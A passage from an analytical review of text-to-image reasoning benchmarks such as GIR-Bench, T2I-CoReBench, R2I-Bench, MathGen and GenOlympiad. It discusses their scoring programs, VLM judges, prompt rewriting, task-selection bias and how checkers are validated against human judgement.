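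The program compares the number of each animal with the puzzle's solution, but it does not check the prompt's condition by counting legs. Three ducks and a dog pass even if one duck is sitting on its feet, while two ducks and two dogs fail even if two legs are hidden and exactly ten are visible. The prompt makes such cases less likely by telling the model to display all the animals clearly.

The program checks spatial layout by comparing bounding boxes. When the prompt puts animals on the left and vehicles on the right, the boxes for the dog and the cat must both be to the left of the boxes for the bicycle and the car.

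The text task has 60 short quotes and slogans. PP-OCRv5 reads the image, and the program keeps the pieces of text with a confidence above 0.5. Models often add other words to a billboard or poster when the prompt doesn't quote the text, so the score ignores anything extra:

substring score = target words found in the image's text / words in the target

Li and colleagues compare it with an ordinary accuracy score for the target "Make It Happen":

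| Text in the image | Substring score | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Make It Happen | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poster says xxxxx Make It Happen | 1.00 | about 0 |
| MakeItHappen | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Make It | 0.67 | 0.50 |

"Make It Hap" would also score 0.67, because a partial word gets no credit. The score is lenient in other ways. As defined, it ignores word order, and the "it" of "Just do it" could match the middle of "with". It also doesn't penalize extra text, so a billboard covered in gibberish gets full marks if the slogan appears somewhere on it.

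These are the results for six of the models. Bagel appears twice because it can write out its reasoning before it draws.

| Model | Numerical | Spatial | Text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.227 | 0.134 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.045 | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.159 |
| Bagel | 0.056 | 0.287 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
| Bagel with reasoning | 0.249 | 0.460 | 0.120 | 0.276 |
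| Qwen-Image | 0.153 | 0.368 | 0.150 | 0.224 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.328 | 0.724 | 0.813 | 0.622 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.362 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.650 |

Qwen-Image scored 0.943 on LongText-Bench, where the prompt supplies whole paragraphs to copy, but only 0.150 on slogans of a few words that it had to identify first. The two metrics differ, but poor lettering is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

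Numerical reasoning was the hardest task for both commercial models. Some of their errors are probably counting errors, since models do worse with two kinds of object than with one. But when Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o's image generator, which is GPT Image 1, it was nearly perfect at drawing up to four objects of one kind.

Li and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.96 between GIR-Bench's automatic scores and human ones. They combined scores across all of the benchmark's tasks, including image editing, so the correlation is between averages and does not measure how often automatic and human verdicts agree on single images. VLM judges agreed less with people and tended to overrate weak results.

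### Prompts that need a judge

Many implicit prompts can't be reduced to counts, bounding boxes or strings. T2I-CoReBench covers eight types of reasoning, with 90 prompts for each. The table gives the partial scores, in per cent, of a leading open model and of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro).

| Type | Example | Qwen-Image-2512 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | three robots, one of which always lies | 42.7 | 90.8 |
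| Behavioural | a row of dominoes after the first one falls | 34.6 | 73.6 |
| Hypothetical | a world where all vehicles have square wheels | 53.6 | 77.8 |
| Procedural | a sheet of paper after several folds | 82.0 | 90.7 |
| Generalisation | a new scene that follows the pattern of earlier ones | 62.0 | 90.4 |
| Analogical | clouds arranged like a honeycomb | 57.2 | 84.2 |
| Commonsense | a bat in the daytime, which should be asleep upside down | 60.3 | 77.0 |
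| Reconstructive | a theft, from a missing earring and a black feather | 21.7 | 76.7 |
| Average | | 51.7 | 82.7 |

Li and colleagues tested 38 models for T2I-CoReBench, and Nano Banana Pro had the highest reasoning score. On the composition prompts, which state everything the image must contain, two models averaged 83.7 and 89.7.

A model that draws an ordinary scene instead of following the premise can still get a decent partial score on some types of prompt, because many of the points need no reasoning. A prompt about square wheels, for example, also includes objects that the rule doesn't affect, and the checklist has questions about both. Qwen-Image-2512 got 88.7% of the unaffected objects right but 21.6% of the affected ones. The split is similar on the behavioural prompts, with 88.3% for things that should stay the same and 20.9% for things that should change.

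Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the images, one question at a time. It receives the prompt for context and is instructed to answer "yes" only on clear visual evidence. Its balanced accuracy against human annotators was 81.1%, but the test used only composition prompts and images from GPT Image 1. Li and colleagues argue that questions about reasoning also reduce to checking objects, attributes and relations. That seems right for a square wheel but less certain for physical consequences, which VLM judges often missed in FineGRAIN.

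Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-ReasonBench*, use 800 prompts, 200 for each of four types:

- **Idioms**, such as a joke that "breaks the ice" at a meeting, where the image should show people relaxing.
- **Text design**, such as a poster for a workshop, where the model has to decide what the poster says.
- **Entities**, such as the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, which is Dolly the sheep.
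- **Science**, such as an iron ball on a trampoline, which should sag deeply.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 receives each prompt and any hidden meaning it has, then writes questions with scoring criteria. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, then describes the image and scores it. Three people rated 400 images, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic score was 0.74 for text design, 0.67 for idioms, 0.61 for entities and 0.58 for science. VQAScore, which measures only whether the image matches the prompt, had almost the same correlation for entities.

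GPT Image 1 had the highest accuracy in 2025, at 78.7, followed by Gemini 2.0 at 64.8 and the best open model, HiDream-I1, at 57.0. The later version, *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2026), extends the study to 16 models. It concludes that many can't interpret complex prompts, and that even those with stronger reasoning often fail to draw what they have understood.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *R2I-Bench*, cover seven types of reasoning with 3,068 prompts: commonsense, compositional, logical, numerical, mathematical, causal and concept mixing. GPT-4o scores each question 0, 0.5 or 1, and the questions have different weights:

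R2I-Score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Questions about reasoning have weights of 7 to 10, those about contents stated in the prompt 4 to 6, and those about image quality 1 to 3. In one prompt, all vehicles turn into boats when it rains, and the model has to draw a street with cars on a rainy day. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew an ordinary wet street with cars. The image earned 4 points for the street, 4 for the rain and 2 for its appearance, but lost 10 for the missing boats and 3 for how well the boats fit the scene. It therefore scored 10/23, or 0.43, without showing any of the required inference. This makes the model's average of 0.45 over the whole benchmark less impressive, though it was the highest of any open model without a rewriter.

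GPT Image 1 scored 0.77 overall but only 0.58 on mathematical prompts, where most open models scored below 0.15. To compare R2I-Score with human judgment, students chose between images from two models. R2I-Score had a pairwise accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 62.9% for VQAScore. Because the comparison used only two models, it is limited evidence that the score is reliable for all 17 models.

GenExam gives image models exam questions. In a March 2026 table on Wizwand's *Nano Banana Pro* page, which collects benchmark results, one system averages 93.7, another 58.8, and several score below 30. The benchmark clearly separates strong systems from weak ones, but the leader has little room left to improve. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide.

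### Working out the answer or drawing it

If a prompt poses a puzzle and the model incorrectly draws two ducks and two dogs, it may have solved the puzzle wrongly, or solved it correctly and then drawn the wrong animals. Researchers have tried several ways of telling these failures apart, since the image looks the same in both cases.

#### Stating the answer

The simplest control is a second prompt that states the answer, such as "a photo of three ducks and one dog". The puzzle can't be used to judge a model's reasoning if the model fails this prompt too. A model that fails only the puzzle is able to draw the scene, so its failure had another cause.

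GIR-Bench compares implicit prompts, which describe a subject, with explicit prompts, which name it, on a set of 300 animals, plants and places separate from the puzzles. For example, one implicit prompt describes the bronze that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that now stands near New York's stock exchange, while the explicit version names the Charging Bull. The score is the similarity between the generated image and real photographs, as measured by the vision model DINOv3. Every model tested scored lower with the description than with the name, often by a wide margin.

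The models could therefore draw these things better than their results on implicit prompts suggest. The comparison doesn't show whether a model failed to identify the sculpture or identified it and then drew something else.

#### Testing the same model's understanding

Some models, including Bagel, can answer questions about images as well as generate them, so GIR-Bench also tests whether they recognise the same animals, plants and places in photographs. Bagel answered 93.7% of the questions correctly, while its images from the implicit prompts scored 0.295.

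The difference between the two scores has no meaning, because one is the share of correct answers and the other is an average similarity. The tasks also give the model different information. A model that recognises the Charging Bull in a photograph knows what the sculpture looks like, but may not be able to name it from a sentence about Di Modica. A written question with the same clues would match the drawing task better.

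Bagel's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In one case, Li and colleagues found that Bagel had correctly worked out the phrase "I Have a Dream" and included it in an expanded prompt, but the image didn't show it. When they gave Bagel the expanded prompt as a new request, it drew the phrase correctly. The model could work out the phrase and draw it, so the failure was in passing the phrase from the reasoning step to the drawing step. This single example can't show how common such failures are.

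#### Rewriting the prompt

For T2I-CoReBench, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the reasoning prompts as descriptions of the finished picture. One worked example in o3's instructions has red, blue and green robots that each hold one tool: a hammer, a scanner or a wrench. One robot always lies and has an antenna. Green says that red is lying, red says that blue has the hammer and red has the wrench, and blue says that it has the scanner. Only red can be the liar, so red has the hammer, blue the scanner and green the wrench. The image model receives only this arrangement and has to draw it.

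The table shows what rewriting did on three benchmarks, with R2I-Score converted to per cent.

| Benchmark | Rewriter | Image model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CoReBench, reasoning | o3 | FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 44.3 | 65.5 |
| T2I-CoReBench, reasoning | o3 | Qwen-Image | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| T2I-CoReBench, reasoning | o3 | GPT Image 1 | 69.0 | 79.9 |
| T2I-CoReBench, reasoning | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 73.6 | 78.2 |
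| T2I-ReasonBench | GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 49.3 | 71.6 |
| T2I-ReasonBench | GPT-4o | Bagel | 49.7 (with its own reasoning) | 66.7 |
| T2I-ReasonBench | GPT-4o | GPT Image 1 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| R2I-Bench | GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 45 | 58 |

Gains differed widely by type of reasoning, which the averages don't show. Qwen-Image's score on logic puzzles rose from 41.1 to 85.1 once o3 had solved them. This was higher than its average of 78.0 on composition prompts, so little difficulty remained after the puzzle was solved. In R2I-Bench, scores on causal prompts rose from 0.18 to 0.76, but scores on mathematical prompts rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. GPT-4o could describe how to rotate and shrink a pentagon, for example, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium still drew a jumble of shapes.

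Rewriting the prompts did not fix other failures. An image model explicitly told to draw square wheels drew round ones, and one given a description of a waterfall flowing upwards drew it flowing down. A prompt for nineteen brown dogs and seventeen grey dogs required no reasoning from the rewriter, but the image still had the wrong numbers.

Not all of the gain from rewriting comes from supplying the missing reasoning. Rewritten prompts are also longer and describe the scene more explicitly, which helps even when there is nothing to infer, as Flux.1-dev's gain on GenEval's plain prompts showed. On T2I-CoReBench, o3 had also written a third of the original prompts and checklists, so its rewrites may reflect the same assumptions as the checklists about what the picture should contain. A rewriter can also get the answer wrong, which makes the image model look worse than it is.

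A short, human-checked statement of the answer would avoid most of these problems. R2I-Bench already has one for every prompt, as a reference caption. In the caption for the street full of boats, it is raining and boats have replaced the cars.

#### Scoring the text, the steps and the answer separately

*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (June 2026) has image models write out complete solutions inside the image. The tasks are 400 school science questions, 300 questions about long passages and 500 competition mathematics problems. Each model first copies encyclopaedia passages of 64 to 512 words, which requires no reasoning. Stable Diffusion XL and TextDiffuser-2 failed even the short passages, so the study left them out of the reasoning tasks.

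GPT-5.2 extracts the solution from the image, then checks whether the final answer is right and, separately, whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The step score is the share of valid steps. These are the results for copying and mathematics, with two language models that answer in ordinary text for comparison.

| Model | Character error rate, copying | Correct answers | Valid steps |
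|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (text only) | 0.002 | 0.934 | 0.969 |
| Qwen3-8B (text only) | 0.000 | 0.838 | 0.917 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.049 | 0.728 | 0.845 |
| GPT Image 1.5, medium quality | 0.091 | 0.520 | 0.615 |
| GPT Image 1.5, low quality | 0.263 | 0.011 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.506 | 0.761 | 0.419 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.426 | 0.678 | 0.507 |
| Flux.2 Pro | 1.352 | 0.608 | 0.376 |

Scoring answers and steps separately shows when a model gives the right answer with invalid steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got more answers right than GPT Image 2, but fewer than half of its steps were valid. On the science questions, 98.1% of its answers were correct, but only 31.9% of its steps were valid. Most of these images would be useless as worked solutions, even with the right answer.

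The study argues that unreadable text can't explain the bad steps. GPT-4.1 judged 99.6% of the characters in Gemini's mathematics images to be clear, and its clarity ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings. But a clear character can be the wrong one. In the copying task, Gemini had a character error rate of 0.506 even though the OCR software reported 95% confidence. If the model draws a clear 7 in place of an intended 9, the judge counts the false step as a reasoning error.

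Poor drawing might account for many wrong answers. GPT Image 1.5's share of correct answers rose from 1.1% at low quality to 52.0% at medium quality, and the setting presumably affects its drawing rather than its algebra. The strongest evidence for a real loss of reasoning comes from GPT Image 2, which copies text fairly accurately but still falls 20 points short of GPT-5.2 on answers. Having GPT Image 2 copy a correct solution into an image would help separate the two causes, since any wrong steps would be drawing errors and the rest of the gap would come from reasoning.

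R2I-Bench's breakdown of errors doesn't separate failures of reasoning from failures of drawing. Chen and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the errors of four image models to reasoning, including 93.7% for GPT Image 1. But they classify each error by which aspect of the image is wrong, so a pentagon at the wrong angle counts as a reasoning error whether the model worked out the wrong angle or failed to draw the right one.

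### Whose reasoning the score measures

These results support the objection that such benchmarks measure the language model that feeds the image model. HiDream-I1, which uses the language model Llama 3 to help process the prompt, led the other open models on T2I-ReasonBench by more than six points. When GPT-4o rewrote the prompts for all the models, this lead disappeared, and six of the seven diffusion models scored between 68.7 and 71.6. Most of the original difference between those six came from how they processed the prompt.

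The usual argument for testing the system as a whole is that people use it that way. Someone who asks for a picture of the city that hosted the Olympics in 2021 wants Tokyo, whichever component supplies the answer. For this prompt, Gemini 2.0 wrote a plan that named Tokyo before it drew the image. Outsiders often can't separate the parts of a commercial system anyway. OpenAI, for example, hasn't published how GPT Image 1 works.

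A score on the original prompts is the right one for choosing a product, but it is a poor basis for claims about image generation, such as the suggestion by Li and colleagues that models which combine language and image generation have an intrinsic advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image led Qwen-Image by 24.3 points on T2I-CoReBench's original reasoning prompts, but by only 5.5 when both received prompts rewritten by o3. A user of Qwen-Image could get most of Gemini's advantage by having a good language model rewrite the prompts first.

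The image model still matters when a language model does the reasoning first. No rewriter's prompt led to a correct drawing of the pentagon, and GPT Image 1 scored below 80 on four of T2I-CoReBench's eight reasoning types even after o3 had worked out what to draw. Publishing scores for both the original prompts and prompts that state the answer would let readers see how much of a system's failure comes from reasoning and how much from drawing.

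## Checking programs written for individual tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026 give every prompt its own checking program. GenEval, by contrast, applies the same few rules to all its prompts, and none of those rules could check whether a sector of a pie chart is one-seventh of the circle, or whether a compass needle points at the sun.

### MathGen

*MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image models can draw mathematics correctly. The first version, from March 2026, had 900 problems, and the revised version has 420. The problems cover seven domains: counting, angles, fractions and ratios, functions, plane geometry, solid geometry and sets.

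Each problem has a Python script that extracts the relevant structure from the image and tests a list of conditions. The image passes only if it meets all of them. The scripts mostly use long-established computer-vision methods. Contour detection traces the outlines of shapes, the Hough transform finds straight lines, and colour analysis identifies which pixels have a given colour. OCR reads labels, and the object detector RT-DETR counts objects.

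One prompt asks for a pie chart with two sectors, the smaller of which is red and covers exactly 1/7 of the circle. A script for this problem could work as follows:

1. Contour detection finds the circle. If its radius is 300 pixels, it covers about 282,700 pixels.
2. Colour analysis finds the red pixels inside the circle and checks that they form one sector.
3. The script divides the number of red pixels by the area of the circle. In a perfect chart there are about 40,400 red pixels, which gives 0.143.
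4. The script compares the result with 1/7 and allows a small error.

If the model draws 1/8 instead, the result is 0.125. A tolerance of 0.02 accepts that chart and a tolerance of 0.01 rejects it, so the tolerance determines how strictly the script enforces the word "exactly" in the prompt. The script can also reject a perfect chart. If the model prints a white label inside the red sector and the label covers a tenth of it, the result falls to 0.129, which fails at a tolerance of 0.01.

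#### Results by domain

Nano Banana Pro passed 53.7% of the problems in the revised version of MathGen, while the best open model passed 11.1%. Nano Banana Pro scored 42.0% on the first version, and the MathGen project page showed that figure as of May 2026, so a MathGen score is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the 30 models passed in the first version. Each model generated one image per problem, and each domain had about 35 problems. Janus-Pro-7B is a small open model.

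| Domain | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1.5 | Qwen-Image | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 42.9 | 60.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Angles | 20.0 | 17.1 | 5.7 | 20.0 |
| Fractions and ratios | 25.7 | 37.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Functions | 51.4 | 17.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Plane geometry | 74.3 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sets | 40.0 | 37.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Solid geometry | 40.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that counting is easier than tasks that depend on precise structure. GPT-Image-1.5's results fit that conclusion, but Nano Banana Pro did better on functions, and much better on plane geometry, than on counting.

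The angle scores seem unreliable. Janus-Pro-7B passed as many angle problems as Nano Banana Pro but failed every problem in the other six domains. Some angle problems require only a type of angle, such as an acute one, which a model can draw by luck. If enough problems are like this, the domain can't separate good models from bad ones, even if the scripts measure angles accurately.

#### Plain and realistic scenes

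MathGen also tests the same kinds of requirement in plain and realistic scenes. A model may have to fill three-quarters of a rectangle in a plain scene and three-quarters of a laboratory beaker in a realistic one. A model that manages only the rectangle can represent the fraction, but not in a more detailed picture.

In the first version, GPT-Image-1 passed 28.4% of the plain problems and 16.7% of the realistic ones, and Nano Banana fell from 14.9% to 3.3%. Many weaker models passed no realistic problems. Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that realistic scenes add difficulty, but two models scored higher on the realistic problems. Nano Banana Pro rose from 42.0% to 53.3%, and Seedream 4.0 from 12.5% to 25.0%.

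Familiarity may be part of the reason. Some models could draw a clock showing the right time but not a precise angle between two lines, probably because clocks are common in training images. Liu and colleagues had edited the realistic prompts to ask for clear viewpoints and visible structures, so that the scripts could analyze the pictures. These edits may also have made the pictures easier to draw.

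### What a fixed script guarantees

Liu and colleagues describe their method as purely deterministic and free of the biases of VLM judges, but determinism only guarantees that the same image always gets the same verdict. RT-DETR is a trained model, like GenEval's detector. If it merges two overlapping apples into one box, it will do so every time the script runs, and the pie chart with a label would also fail every time.

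To test the first version, the researchers confirmed that the scripts rejected images made to break the requirements. This shows that the scripts catch errors, but not that they accept correct images. For the revised version, the researchers report that the scripts agreed with people 95.4% of the time, which is better evidence because it counts both wrong images accepted and correct images rejected. But if a model passes 10% of the problems, a script that rejected every image would still agree with people 90% of the time.

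A benchmark can check pictures without any trained models, but only by restricting what the pictures contain. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces VVRBench, a set of 10,000 prompts for circles, squares and triangles in eight colours on a plain background. The checking program separates the pixels by colour, treats each connected region as an object and classifies its outline. It then checks each kind of constraint, such as "left of" or "twice as many", with one small function, so no task needs its own script.

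The program also generates the prompts. To guarantee that each one can be satisfied, it places random shapes, lists the constraints that hold in that scene, and builds the prompt from some of them. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 got 86.9% of the images completely right, compared with 19.2% for the best open model, FLUX.2 [dev]. The method wouldn't work on photographs, where a red cup has highlights and shadows and may stand in front of a red curtain.

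### GenOlympiad

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) checks realistic pictures by using a VLM to find the evidence and a program to determine what follows from it. The benchmark appeared in October 2026 and has 801 prompts, averaging 199 words, on nine "capability axes". Claude Opus 5 wrote a checking program for each prompt, following human instructions and using 43 standard operations such as cropping the image at given coordinates.

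One prompt asks for 23 dice that sum to 131. Since 23 sixes make 138, almost every die has to show a five or a six. Sixteen sixes and seven fives would work. The check has four stages:

1. **Easy questions.** The VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers questions such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. A single "no" gives the image a score of zero.
2. **Marking the evidence.** The program draws a box around each die that the VLM has located. The VLM looks at the marked image and checks the boxes. If any are wrong, the program repeats the step, up to a fixed number of attempts.
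3. **Reading.** The VLM reports the number on each die, and the program saves it in a file with the size and position of the box.
4. **Verdict.** A fixed Python script counts the dice in the file and adds up their numbers.

If a model draws 23 dice that sum to 129, the image passes the question about the count but fails the one about the sum. Its strict score is 0, and its partial score is the weight the program gives the count. The benchmark averages 2.2 of these hard questions per prompt.

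Other tasks need different marks. When a prompt asks for a compass needle that points toward the setting sun, the program extends the needle into a line, outlines the sun and tests whether the line crosses the outline. Of the 801 tasks, 557 need evidence marked on the image.

The VLM does no arithmetic and searches for the dice without being given the expected number. This removes one source of bias, since Hayes and colleagues found that VLMs were sometimes more likely to accept an image when given the prompt.

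#### How well the checks agree with people

Hu and colleagues had 41 people answer 365 of the benchmark's questions about images from five models, with three people per question. The automatic answer matched the majority on 95.3% of the questions. On 117 hard questions that needed marked evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the VLM answered directly and 91.5% when the program marked the evidence first. This gain with the same VLM supports the benchmark's central idea.

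The choice of VLM mattered much less. GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 were each tried in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and any two of the three models agreed on at least 96.7% of the questions.

Most of the remaining errors are false failures. The automatic check failed 13 (7%) of the 187 questions that people passed, and passed four (2%) of the 178 that people failed. The strict score requires an image to pass every question, so each question adds another chance of a false failure. The dice prompt has at least two easy and two hard questions. If a correct image had an independent 93% chance of passing each of these four, it would pass them all about 75% of the time. Strict scores for strong models are therefore probably too low. For the weakest models, which score about 1%, a few false passes could account for part of the score.

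An exact rule can magnify small reading errors, as the dice total shows. If the VLM misreads one six as a five, a correct total of 131 becomes 130 and the script rejects the image. Even if the VLM read each die correctly 99% of the time, it would read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time (0.99²³ ≈ 0.79).

Comparing human and automatic verdicts can't reveal a badly written program, because people answered the program's questions and the same script turned their answers into verdicts. If Claude Opus 5 misread a prompt or left out a requirement, the two verdicts would agree and both would be wrong. Hu and colleagues checked the programs with manual spot checks and more AI review.

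The method also requires many VLM reads, an average of 59.5 per image. Testing one model with one image per prompt takes about 48,000 reads, compared with 13,536 questions for T2I-CoReBench, which has more prompts.

### Scores on GenOlympiad

The table gives strict scores in per cent. The third column of scores is for GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. For the last two columns, language models drew the pictures by writing code for a web page.

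| Axis | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | GPT-6 Astra, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | 12 lines of rhyme, all ending in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Latent computation | 23 dice that sum to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Counterfactual instructions | a football team celebrating last place | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 38.4 |
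| Symbolic systems | a molecule drawn from its text code | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Long-range consistency | a character's clothes across a comic | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Quantity and precision | exact ratios, angles or ruler readings | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| Physical consistency | where water jets from different heights land | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
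| Spatial and 3D reasoning | a drawing in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | clocks showing two countries' time difference | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Overall | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

Among image models given the original prompts, Nano Banana Pro scored highest. Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 15.1, level with GPT-Image-2.5, and no open model scored above 3.5. In a second run, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.2 overall, but its score on symbolic systems fell from 20.5 to 13.5, so small differences on a single axis mean little.

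#### Rewriting the prompt and drawing with code

Rewriting the prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score, from 14.9 to 33.0. Most of the improvement probably came from solving the problem in advance rather than from fuller descriptions, because rewriting with PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built to improve prompts, gave a score of only 15.1. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol was largest on latent computation, where the rewriter can work out which numbers the dice should show, but the strict score fell on spatial and 3D reasoning.

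This result suggests that the benchmark still contains many tasks it was designed to exclude. Hu and colleagues had told the agents that generated the tasks to avoid any whose final picture can be described in words, because a language model could work out the answer and simplify the prompt.

GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 by writing code that a browser turned into a picture. It could look up facts on the web, but it couldn't load existing pictures or see its own result. Hu and colleagues attribute the high scores of such coding models to reasoning. Writing code also helps because a program can place exactly 37 circles or draw a line at exactly 20 degrees.

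GPT-5.6 Sol appears in the table both as a rewriter and as a coder, which helps separate the two explanations. It scored almost the same in both roles on text fidelity, and its scores were close on latent computation, so on these axes GPT-Image-2.5 could draw a known answer about as reliably as code could. On spatial and 3D reasoning, the coder scored 28.2 and the rewriter 12.5, and the coder also led clearly on symbolic systems. Exact drawing seems to matter more on these last two axes, although web access may have helped the coder.

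GPT-4.1 rated the images for aesthetics from 0 to 10 and gave the pictures made with code lower scores, 4.61 for both coding models compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. But Seedream 5.0 Pro, another leading image model, scored only 4.62.

### Prompts chosen because models fail them

The benchmark's tasks were selected for difficulty, so Nano Banana Pro's strict score of 23.9 doesn't mean that it fails three-quarters of ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues started with about 1,600 ideas and tested tasks on five models: OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 Pro. They kept a task only if fewer than three of these models got full marks and the average score was either below 35, or below 60 with at least one model scoring zero. GPT-Image-2 scores 10.2 on the resulting benchmark, though it reaches 74.6% on GenExam's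 exam questions.

This kind of selection can also distort rankings. The researchers generated new images after the selection, so the five models weren't scored on their unlucky first attempts, but the tasks still favour models whose weaknesses differ from those of the five. Using several model families reduces this bias, as Hu and colleagues intended.

GPT-Image-2 influenced the choice of tasks even before this filter, because the handwritten examples for the task-generating agents showed its typical failures. The nine examples of tasks to avoid were ones it had solved, such as placing eight objects in a chain of relations or turning three meshed gears by the right amount. Seedream failed eight of the nine. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of what OpenAI's model does best, which could also put its successor, GPT-Image-2.5, at a disadvantage.

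VVRBench gives some reason to take this concern about selection seriously. On 720 especially complex arrangements of shapes, Li and colleagues found that GPT-Image-2.5 solved 21.4%, GPT-Image-2 solved 10.3% and Nano Banana Pro solved 4.6%. On GenOlympiad, Nano Banana Pro is ahead of both GPT models. The benchmarks differ in many ways besides selection, and coloured shapes are a narrow test, but the reversal shows that neither benchmark ranks how precisely models follow instructions in general.

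### Images that the benchmark withholds

When the program can't mark the evidence reliably within the maximum number of attempts, GenOlympiad leaves the task out of that model's score. This can happen when objects are too small, overlap too much or blend into the background. Leaving these tasks out keeps the checker's failures from lowering an image model's score, but different models are then scored on different sets of tasks.

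Weak models lose more tasks to failed markings. Across 25 models and set-ups, the rank correlation between the share of failed markings and the strict score was −0.92. The image model causes some of these failures, because marking also fails when lettering is unreadable or the picture contains the wrong objects. Leaving such images out raises a weak model's score. Some open models also skip about 20 tasks because the prompts are too long for them.

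Suppose a benchmark withholds 10% of a strong model's images and 24% of the rest pass. The share of all images that are correct is then between 21.6% and 31.6%, depending on how many of the withheld images are correct. For a weak model with 30% withheld and a 3% pass rate, the range is 2.1% to 32.1%. The weak model's true figure is probably near the bottom of its range, but readers can't tell that from the score alone. Publishing the withheld share beside each score, as Hu and colleagues do, lets readers calculate these limits.

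The alternative is to count unclear images as failures. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of counting, in which people first judged whether each image was valid, meaning that its objects could be counted. For traffic lights, 87.8% of Qwen-Image-2512's images were valid, but only 15.6% of FLUX.2 [dev]'s were. Excluding invalid images would have removed most of FLUX.2 [dev]'s images from the comparison. Two annotators agreed on the validity of 85.6% of the traffic-light images, and they gave the same count for every image they both accepted.

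### Comparison with human preferences

GenOlympiad's partial scores correlate strongly with three public rankings, Image Arena, LMArena and Design Arena, in which people choose between pairs of images. Hu and colleagues did not design the benchmark to predict these preferences, but they suggest it could serve as a good proxy for them.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models range from Sana, with 0.6 billion parameters, to the best commercial systems. Almost any measure of quality would put most of them in a similar order. Even the share of withheld tasks correlates with the rankings, with more popular models having a smaller share withheld. Agreement about the top models would be stronger evidence, but Nano Banana Pro leads the image models on GenOlympiad by a wide margin and is only in the middle of all three preference rankings.

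## Agreement with human judgement and benchmark drift

Researchers validate an automatic checker by having people judge whether each image meets its prompt, then comparing those judgements with the checker's. Public preference rankings measure which pictures people like better, not whether a checker's verdicts are right.

### How researchers validate a checker

Several annotators usually judge each image, and the majority answer becomes the reference. If each annotator were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three would be right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Voting doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators make, such as overlooking a small cup in the background.

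Raw agreement is the share of images on which the checker and human annotators give the same verdict. It is usually compared with how often two annotators agree with each other, but a checker can exceed that rate. If each annotator departs from the consensus on a random 10% of images, two annotators will agree on 82% of images (0.9² + 0.1²), while a checker that always gives the consensus verdict will agree with each annotator on 90%.

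Raw agreement also flatters a checker when nearly every image is correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people accept 97 of 100 images, a checker that passes every image agrees with them 97% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 97%, so the checker's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.

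A checker makes a false pass when it accepts an image that people reject, and a false failure when it rejects an image that people accept. The example below uses invented results for 100 images, 60 of which people accept.

| | Correct images passed | False failures | False passes | Incorrect images failed | Reported score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 57 | 3 | 3 | 37 | 60% | 94% |
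| Checker B | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 60% | 70% |
| Checker C | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50% | 90% |

Checker B is wrong about 30 images, but its score is exactly right because its errors cancel. Checker C is wrong about only 10 images, but its score is 10 points too low.

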